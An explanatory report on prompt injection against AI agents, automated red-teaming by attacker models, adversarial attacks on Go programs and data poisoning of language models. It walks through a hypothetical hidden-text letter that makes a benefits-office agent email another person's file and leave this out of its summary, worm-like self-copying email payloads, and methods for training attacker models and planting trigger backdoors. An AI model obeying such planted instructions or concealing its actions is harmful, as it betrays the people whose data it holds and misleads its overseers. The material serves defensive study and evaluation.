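Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the SQL language to give commands to a database. Suppose a website finds a customer's record by taking the name a visitor types and pasting it into an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database will run it as part of the command, which may let the visitor copy or change the entire database.

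Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, so the database can interpret the command without the name. The database then treats the name only as a value to compare with its records, so text typed by the visitor cannot run as a command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that language models do not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that engineers can separate the two in SQL because a database processes them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers try to impose the distinction with filters, markers and special training, but because the model itself lacks it, he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent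 prompt injection completely.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer access rights tricks into using its own for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, a language model may be the wrong tool.

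This argument shows that there is no guarantee against attacks, but not that they must succeed often, and it concerns current models. David C mentions that some processors tag each piece of memory with its purpose, and someone might design a model that tags each token with its source. But an agent has to interpret a letter to use it, whereas a database can look up a name without interpreting it. In many office tasks, it is hard even in principle to separate data from instructions. If a claimant writes that the office should use a new address from March, the sentence is both information and a request, and a useful agent should act on it or at least pass it on.

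### A letter to a benefits office

A benefits office might use an AI agent that can open case files, read uploaded documents and send email. A claimant uploads a letter from a landlord as proof of rent, and a caseworker asks the agent to compare the letter with the claim.

The letter looks normal but contains a paragraph in white type on a white background. The paragraph is written like an official procedure, with instructions to send another person's case file to an outside address as part of the check and to leave this out of the summary.

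The agent's scaffolding software extracts the letter's text regardless of colour, so the hidden paragraph enters the model's input with the rest. The model receives the office's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and a paragraph that reads like a further step of the same task. If that paragraph is convincing enough, the most probable continuation is a command to open the other person's file.

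The scaffolding runs this command through the office's account. The records system confirms that the account may open the file and returns the contents, which the scaffolding adds to the sequence. The model next produces a command to email the file, and the mail system accepts it because it comes from the office. Finally, the agent correctly reports that the rent in the letter matches the claim, so the caseworker has no reason to look further.

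The claimant could not have opened that file directly. The access checks worked as designed, but they tested the office account's rights, not those of the person whose instruction the agent was following. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can use an injection to do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

A real attacker would have to find out or guess many details, such as which tools the agent has and how the office labels its files. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed commands in the agent's logs can be an early warning. That only helps if somebody monitors the logs, and an attacker can upload letters with many different claims.

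### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent has access to private data
- it reads content that an attacker can influence
- it can send information out.

The benefits agent meets all three because it handles case files, uploaded letters and email. Removing any one would stop this theft. Without email, the agent could still open the wrong file, but the contents would stay inside the office.

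Blocking every route by which an agent can leak data is harder than switching off email. Willison points out that a tool can leak data through any web request, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain the stolen text. A link that the agent gives the user can also leak data when the user clicks on it. Users can also create all three conditions by accident when they connect an agent to tools from different suppliers, as they increasingly do, even if each tool is safe separately.

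Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated such theft by mid-2025. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes did not make the model reliably ignore the attacker's instructions, so an organisation that adds a new outgoing connection to such a product may make the theft possible again.

The three conditions apply only to data theft. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. This attack works without access to private data or a way to send anything out, as long as the model reads the CV and influences the decision. A benefits office faces the same problem if its agent recommends which claims to pay. For public bodies, manipulated decisions may be as serious as stolen files, and an agent that passes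 Willison's test can still be vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

### Instructions that persist and spread

A planted instruction lasts for only one task if the agent starts each task with no text from earlier tasks, but many agents save notes or documents and load them later. If the hidden paragraph makes the agent save the instruction as a note about office procedure, the agent will load it in later tasks even after the office has deleted the letter. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), a classification of such attacks, describes injections that change an agent's instructions across many interactions with users.

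Retrieval-augmented generation has a similar effect. Software searches a store of documents for those relevant to the current request and adds them to the sequence. A malicious email can sit in the store until someone asks about a related subject.

An instruction can also spread from one agent to another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, an attack on email assistants that behaves like a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it works. The malicious email has one part to make the model prioritize the email's instructions, another to make it repeat the whole text in its output, and a third to do the damage, for example by adding confidential details to outgoing mail. An assistant stores the email automatically. When the assistant later drafts a message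 on a related subject, the software retrieves the email, the model copies the text into the draft, and the assistant of whoever receives the new message stores it too.

The researchers tested Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public. In one configuration, about one in five messages an assistant generated compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an assistant that wrote to ten others would infect two of them on average, and the number of infected assistants would double each round. In a chain of 20 assistants, the text kept copying itself and carrying out its attack almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

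These are 2024 models, and the experiment took place in a closed test system, not on public email. It also depended on assistants that stored incoming mail and used the model's output in new messages automatically. A person who reads each draft before it goes out might notice the copied text. *AgentWorm* (2026) claims the first complete chain of infection, persistence and spread in a production-scale system of agents. This attack persists by writing to configuration files that have the same authority as the developer's instructions. Deleting the original message does not end such an attack. Staff would also have to inspect the agent's memory, its configuration and every agent it had written to.

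### Injection and jailbreaking

The letter to the benefits office is an indirect injection, because the claimant never uses the agent. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the application. For example, someone could send the office's public enquiry chatbot a message that overrides its instructions about which records it may discuss.

Injection and jailbreaking harm different people, though they can look similar because the attacker types the prompt in both. A jailbreaker gets what they asked for, such as instructions for making a weapon, and any harm falls on other people or on the developer's reputation. Injection turns the system against the people it works for, such as the caseworker, the office and the person whose file it sends away. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two often dismiss injection because they regard embarrassing answers as the model supplier's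 problem.

Resisting jailbreaks and resisting planted instructions also require different abilities. To resist a jailbreak, the model must recognise that a request is harmful. A planted instruction may ask for something normal, such as forwarding a file, and be wrong only because of who is asking.

In Reflection's tests, the model that refused more harmful requests was also far easier to hijack. Across 15 categories of harm, GPT-OSS-120B refused or deflected between 72% and 95% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for 44% to 65%. The planted message succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B in 32.5% of trials and against DeepSeek V4 Pro in 0.9%. The comparison is imperfect because most of the harmful requests didn't include a jailbreak. Still, an office that chose between these two models by their refusal rates would have picked the one more vulnerable to planted messages.

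### What human attackers achieved

The most detailed public evidence of how well people can write these instructions comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The AI security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks, with a $40,000 prize pool and support from several model developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants controlled one marked part of a document, web page or other source that an agent was reading, and used it to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as adding malicious code to a program it was supposed to repair.

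Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

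These rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions because most scenarios also required concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in roughly half of those cases. More robust models, including Opus 4.5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The harmful-action rates are more relevant to an office, because when an agent emails a case file to a stranger, the data is lost even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

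More capable models were not reliably more secure. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found only a weak correlation (r = −0.31) that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt.

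After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The most likely reason that attacks work across models is that models from different companies learn to follow instructions in similar ways and so share weaknesses. An office that uses a weak model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed against a stronger one.

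The results come from models without the additional filters that many suppliers use, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off. Participants ran each attack only once per model, and successful attacks did not always work again when the researchers repeated them.

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025, with 22 models and a broader set of harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. The similarity to the later 3.2% does not show that security stayed the same, because the models and tasks were different and participants could choose which ones to attack.

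Newer models resist these attacks much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results that Anthropic published in July 2026 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Attacks on the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, about half of what it would have been if the attempts were independent.

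Anthropic also reported no successful attacks in 129 tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A developer's tests of its own model need independent confirmation. Even if the tests were representative and independent of one another, zero successes in 129 would be statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

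Attacks written by people may no longer be a hard enough test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition. But groups of cooperating AI agents still found instructions that worked on models with a reputation for robustness. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were especially vulnerable, although Reflection's fixed message had almost never worked on them.

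## How can one AI system be trained to attack another?

Four years before Kurakin and colleagues set groups of AI agents to write prompt injections, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo plays far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat the attacker.

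### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself and favouring the moves that led to wins. Before each move in a real game, it also searches through possible continuations and their likely outcomes. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. One might expect self-play to make a program hard to exploit, because any weakness gives its opponent, an equally strong copy, a way to win.

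The attacker instead trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it could get better at beating KataGo without getting better at Go. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply but couldn't read the parameters, so its access was between black-box and white-box. Because an untrained attacker would lose almost every game to KataGo and learn little, Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weak version and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

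The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo, playing without search, to end games while KataGo was behind on points. They added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. They then trained a new attacker against that program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the stones.

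More search only partly protects KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, a search that can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then used it without any computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

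### Repairs that last until the next attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of the program's training games. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a later version. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after more training and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training an attacker to beat the latest KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They trained fresh attackers against each:

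| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings, whose shapes varied in ways that people handle easily. The attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much computation to train as its victim. It won only 4% when the victim examined 4,096 positions per move, so nine rounds of training had made the victim harder to attack.

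Tseng and colleagues could defend Go programs against any fixed attack with few resources, but they could not stop newly trained attacks. Go should be an easy case for a defender, because the attacker can make only legal moves and a robust player need not give up any ordinary skill. A program's score against the attacker it trained on is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against the next. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their result shows that great skill does not guarantee robustness, but it does not show that all skilled systems are fragile.

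### Attack by trial and revision

One language model can attack another without being trained to do so. The attacker model receives a goal and writes a text, which software submits to the target model. The software then returns the target's reply to the attacker model, sometimes with a score, and the attacker model writes a new version. This loop needs only black-box access to the target. The attempts improve because the attacker model's input includes all the earlier ones.

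Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used this loop for jailbreaks in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. Their attackers were four reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests in categories such as cybercrime and weapons. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers checked 100 scores by hand and mostly agreed with them.

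The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score at least once across the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each conversation had ten replies, so every request had 360 chances to succeed. The share of individual replies that received the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for requests about cybercrime.

The results also varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to two of the 70 requests, GPT-4o to 43 and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 63 requests and Qwen3 235B on only nine, partly because Qwen3 kept revealing its plan to the target. An organisation that chose Claude 4 Sonnet would have faced a much smaller risk than the overall figure suggests.

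Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the attacks succeeded because the attacking models could reason. When they put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring replies to only about 4% of them. When DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, was the attacker on a sample of requests, four of 900 replies got the top score. They conclude that each new generation of models could weaken the safeguards of earlier ones. But Qwen3's failure shows that reasoning isn't enough. The successful attackers also needed detailed instructions from the researchers, as a short order to jailbreak the target did not work. Still, anyone who has such instructions can easily reuse them.

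A simple countermeasure worked well in a small test. When Hagendorff and colleagues appended a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received, only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 produced a top-scoring reply. They didn't measure how many legitimate requests the target would refuse with the instruction in place, and they hadn't designed the attack to overcome this defence.

Newer attackers use the same loop for prompt injection. *ConArtist* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to attack agents that operate a computer through its screen, and revises its strategy after each failure. Within three attempts, it succeeded in 21.35% of cases against agents running GPT-5.4 and 17.19% against those running Claude Haiku 5.5. The best competing methods succeeded in about 7% and 6%, respectively.

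Kurakin and colleagues run many such loops together. Their software divides attacker agents into teams and gives each team a strategy. The agents can read the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. When a run succeeds, the software can save the strategy for later runs.

The attacking agents also receive partial credit. Kurakin and colleagues give a target tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking, and assign it a task in one. The attacking agents try to make it use a tool from the other. They earn 0.4 points if the target calls the intended tool and up to 0.6 more if it fills in the details correctly. An attack counts as successful only if it scores above 0.99, so partial credit gives an agent feedback on its progress before it succeeds.

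All the target models became much less resistant as the attacker models became more capable. This suggests that a test with a weak attacker can make a target look more secure than it is. But the attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions, and a model that can be tricked into recording a blood pressure reading might still refuse to email a case file. Kurakin and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to combine harmless actions into a harmful one. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. The results are good evidence that models still follow planted instructions, but weaker evidence of how often this would cause serious harm.

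### Success as the reward

Reinforcement learning lets an attacker model keep what it learns in its weights. The model writes a text, software scores the result, and training makes texts like the successful ones more likely. The simplest reward is 1 if the attack on the target succeeds and 0 if it fails.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes the largest known attacker of this kind. OpenAI used as much computation for GPT-Red as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. OpenAI keeps the model for internal use and is the only source of the results.

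GPT-Red trained by a form of self-play alongside several defender models. In each practice scenario, it controlled one piece of text, such as part of a web page, an email or a tool's output. It earned rewards for causing a failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack while still completing their original task, so they could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

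This arrangement is closer to the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go than to KataGo's original self-play, because the attacker and the defender have different jobs. The variety of defenders also affects which strategies the attacker learns. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against only one defender.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues had analysed. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while human participants did so in 13%. These percentages depend partly on how many attempts each side made and are not success rates per attempt.

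OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The company Andon Labs had built the agent. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals:

- cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed
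- making the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50
- cancelling another customer's order.

The stakes were small, but the agent controlled real goods and prices, and GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of how the agent worked. Because GPT-Red practised on a copy, the failed attempts did not happen on the real machine. If an attacker rehearses elsewhere in this way, the benefits office described earlier will not see the failures in its logs.

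OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more robust. It used earlier versions in training from GPT-5.3 onward, and trained GPT-5.6 on injections from the finished version. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model of that family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections in scenarios held back from training. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. One class of attack, which imitates a model's reasoning, worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

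These are large improvements, but the 0.05% figure comes from testing Sol against the attacker that produced its training examples. In Go, a program trained this way nearly always beat the attacker it had trained against but often lost to a new one. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against Sol.

### Learning when every attempt fails

Outsiders who try to train an attacker against a robust model may find that no attempt succeeds, so every reward is zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) shows why this stops training completely and how to get around it.

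In one training method, the attacker model writes a group of K texts for the same case. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives a weight that determines how strongly to encourage or discourage that text. Suppose one text in a group of ten succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful text gets a weight of (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3 and each failed text gets about −0.33. If all ten fail or all ten succeed, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero.

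If each text succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

The term (1 − s)ᴷ is the chance that every text fails, and sᴷ is the chance that every text succeeds. With groups of ten and s = 0.001, the attacker can learn from only about 1% of groups. With s = 0.1, it can learn from about 65%. A target that is too easy creates the same problem, since s = 0.999 also gives about 1%.

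Yin and colleagues used an attacker model with about four billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection cases in which agents do tasks such as shopping or managing software projects. After training directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker never succeeded. The training method gives extra weight to rare successes, but this cannot help when there are none.

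Their remedy resembles the way Wang and colleagues trained their Go attacker. The attacker practises on a series of increasingly robust targets and moves on only when it already succeeds occasionally against the next one. The choice of targets makes an enormous difference:

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR per attempt | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
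| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Practice on GPT-4o-mini hardly helped because the attacker learned to write crude texts that openly contradict the user, which newer models reject. After practice on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. A further stage of training against Luna raised its success rate on the same cases to 1.9% per attempt. This rate was too low for a useful attack, but it gave the attacker enough successes to learn from, and after training against Terra the rate rose to 29.2%.

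If each attempt independently had Terra's overall success rate of 18.3%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in about 87% of cases. The measured figure is 45.0%, so the cases must differ greatly in difficulty, as they did in CAISI's experiment. The attacker succeeded on about four attempts in ten within that 45% of cases and on none in the rest. An office therefore can infer little about its own agent from the average rate, because the agent may belong to either group.

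Making Terra reason for longer gave little protection. The ASR@10 was 43.6% at the highest reasoning effort setting and 48.4% at the lowest.

### Attacks that work on other models

The attacker trained against Terra also worked against models it had not encountered in training. Yin and colleagues tested it on six, and its ASR@10 ranged from 21.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was 47.3% for GPT-6-Luna, from OpenAI's next generation, and 87.1% for a Qwen model that its developers had trained specifically to resist attackers that adapt. Before its training, the attacker almost never succeeded against any of the six.

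A trained attacker that only occasionally succeeds against a new target can improve by learning from those successes. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and the attacker's ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3, which it said resisted injection better. The same attacker reached 73.9% on the new version without further training.

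The results also carried over to new tasks, though less strongly. On AgentDojo, an older set of 629 injection cases, the attacker trained against Terra had an ASR@10 of 29.9% against that model. But transfer can fail. When Damianakis and Psounis tested the method on AgentDojo scenarios, it succeeded in 84.1% of them against Qwen3.6-35B but in only five of 97 (5.2%) against Claude Haiku 5.5.

For each case, Yin and colleagues gave the attacking model information that outsiders usually lack: the user's request to the agent and where the planted text would appear. Someone who sends a letter to a benefits office can guess some of this but will not know the caseworker's exact request. However, training required only ordinary paid access to the target models, so an attacker could practice in private against the model that the office's agent runs on.

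### Two results about GPT-5.6

OpenAI's 0.05% and Yin and colleagues' 93.8% both concern GPT-5.6, but they do not contradict each other. OpenAI tested Sol, while the high rates are for Luna and Terra, which are less robust GPT-5.6 models. The 0.05% is a rate per attempt for what OpenAI calls direct injections, while the 93.8% is an ASR@10 for indirect ones. The attackers also differed, and only GPT-Red had supplied training examples for the model it attacked.

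When Yin and colleagues tried their attacker on Sol, it succeeded in 2.9% of attempts, and its ASR@10 was 7.3%. This confirms that Sol is much harder to attack than Terra, but it also shows that Sol fails far more often than once in 2,000 attempts when the attacker and the tests are unfamiliar. Anthropic's figure for Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark is similar, at 3.1% on one attempt. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the agreement between two separate tests makes a figure of a few percent for indirect injection more believable.

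All these figures for Sol come from attacks that were not trained against it, because Yin and colleagues found Sol too expensive to query for training. They point out that their method only requires an attacker that succeeds occasionally, which theirs already does. On the training cases, it starts at a success rate of 7.9% per attempt on Sol, whereas it started at 1.9% on Terra. Further training would probably raise its success rate on Sol, but nobody knows by how much.

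### Does automation favour the attacker or the defender?

A developer can use an attacker model for defence by training its own model on the attacks, as OpenAI did. How well this works depends on the variety of the attacks as well as their success rate. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model. One succeeded 68.75% of the time during its training and the other 33.39%. The researchers then trained one copy of the Qwen model on each attacker's output and tested both copies with attacks that were in neither copy's training data. Under the strongest of these attacks, the copy trained on the more successful attacker's output failed 47.5% of the time and the other copy 27.5%.

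The likely reason is that an attacker rewarded for each success tends to find one trick and keep rewording it, so the defender learns to resist only that trick. He and colleagues instead reward the attacker for successful texts that its earlier strategies cannot explain. Three models trained on the results failed in 0% to 10% of cases against attackers that revised their texts over many attempts, and remained almost as useful for ordinary tasks. This is promising, but the researchers tested their own defence.

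Damianakis and Psounis also look for a variety of successful attacks. Their attacker tries each of the 132 ways to construct an injection on a published list and revises those that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it found successful attacks for over 90% of the list's 34 broader techniques, while none of the other attackers they ran covered more than 65%. They also cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on one technique. A developer that tests only with general attackers may therefore miss a weakness and overestimate how well its model resists attack.

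Training the attacker and the defender together also helps defend against jailbreaks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) did this with a Qwen model and then tested the model against established attacks. The success rate of an attack in which a language model rewrites its prompts fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The training had focused on readable prompts, and the defence was weaker against an attack that uses white-box access to compute strings of tokens, whose success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

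Developers have an advantage because they can spend far more on an attacker model than most criminals can, train their own system against it before release, and keep it secret. Kurakin and colleagues note that researchers rarely publish their attacker models or code, for fear of misuse. Without them, outsiders usually can't rerun an attack when a new model comes out, so a buyer often has only the developer's word that the model resists it. Yin and colleagues, and Damianakis and Psounis, did publish their code, which helps both buyers and attackers.

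Attackers have an advantage because once a developer releases a model, its weights stay the same until the next version, and anyone with access can train against them. Automation makes the search for attacks easier for both sides, but an attacker can stop after finding one kind of text that works, while the developer has to keep searching to find and fix them all. Tseng and colleagues measured this imbalance in their nine rounds of training, where finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

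So far, automation seems to give the few developers that use it heavily an advantage over outsiders with modest means, who in turn have an advantage over other developers. The same small attacker model had an ASR@10 of 7.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It is hard to say how secure even the leading developers' models are until someone trains a strong attacker directly against a model like Sol.

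An update can also make a model more vulnerable to existing attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated jailbreak attacks on successive Claude models. The success rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, a minor update. Part of the rise came from Fable 5.1 refusing fewer requests overall, but simple persuasive prompts also worked better on the requests it did answer. An office that tested Fable 5 and accepted the update automatically would have been relying on outdated results.

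## How can a model be compromised before it is deployed?

The attacks described so far target a finished model. An attacker who can influence training can instead build in a weakness before anyone buys the model. This is called data poisoning. The attacker usually aims to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only under certain conditions, because testers would soon notice a model that misbehaved all the time.

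### What training does with planted data

Suppose a criminal wants a classifier of identity documents to accept forgeries. They get a few hundred forged documents into its training data, each with the same small mark in one corner and the label "genuine". The classifier can fit these labels most easily by relying on the mark. It still learns from the rest of the data to reject forgeries without the mark. Once the classifier is in use, the criminal can add the mark to any forgery to try to get it accepted.

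To compromise a language model, an attacker can publish documents in which a rare phrase comes just before the behaviour they want. Training raises the probability of each token given the ones before it, so the model learns to produce the behaviour after the phrase. Ordinary documents almost never contain the phrase, so they probably do little to weaken this association, however many there are.

An accuracy test that does not include the trigger measures only the model's normal behaviour, which the attacker has left intact. A tester is also very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, for example, is one of 10¹⁵ possible sequences.

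### What it costs to tamper with a dataset

Much early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so in practice.

One attack exploits image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Developers download the images later, and by then some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy these names and supply different images. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. Some earlier attacks needed only 0.01% of the data, but in those attacks the attacker could also write the captions.

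The second attack targets the snapshots of Wikipedia that developers use for training. Volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the software that makes the snapshot visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before the software reaches it, and the edit stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

The prices are now out of date. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten datasets adopted cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes, so a developer can reject a swapped image. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing, and it doesn't detect images that were already malicious when the maintainers first collected them.

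### The 250-document study

Larger models train on more text, so they should be harder to poison if an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Larger models received proportionally more clean text.

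Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic explains that it was convenient because the researchers could measure it without training the models further. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training of finished chat models so that they would obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

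The study does not show that 250 documents are enough for more complex behaviour or for models above 13 billion parameters. It also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives safety training. ExecutiveGov's trade article *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* overstates the result when it reports that attackers need only post 250 documents online to backdoor a model of any size.

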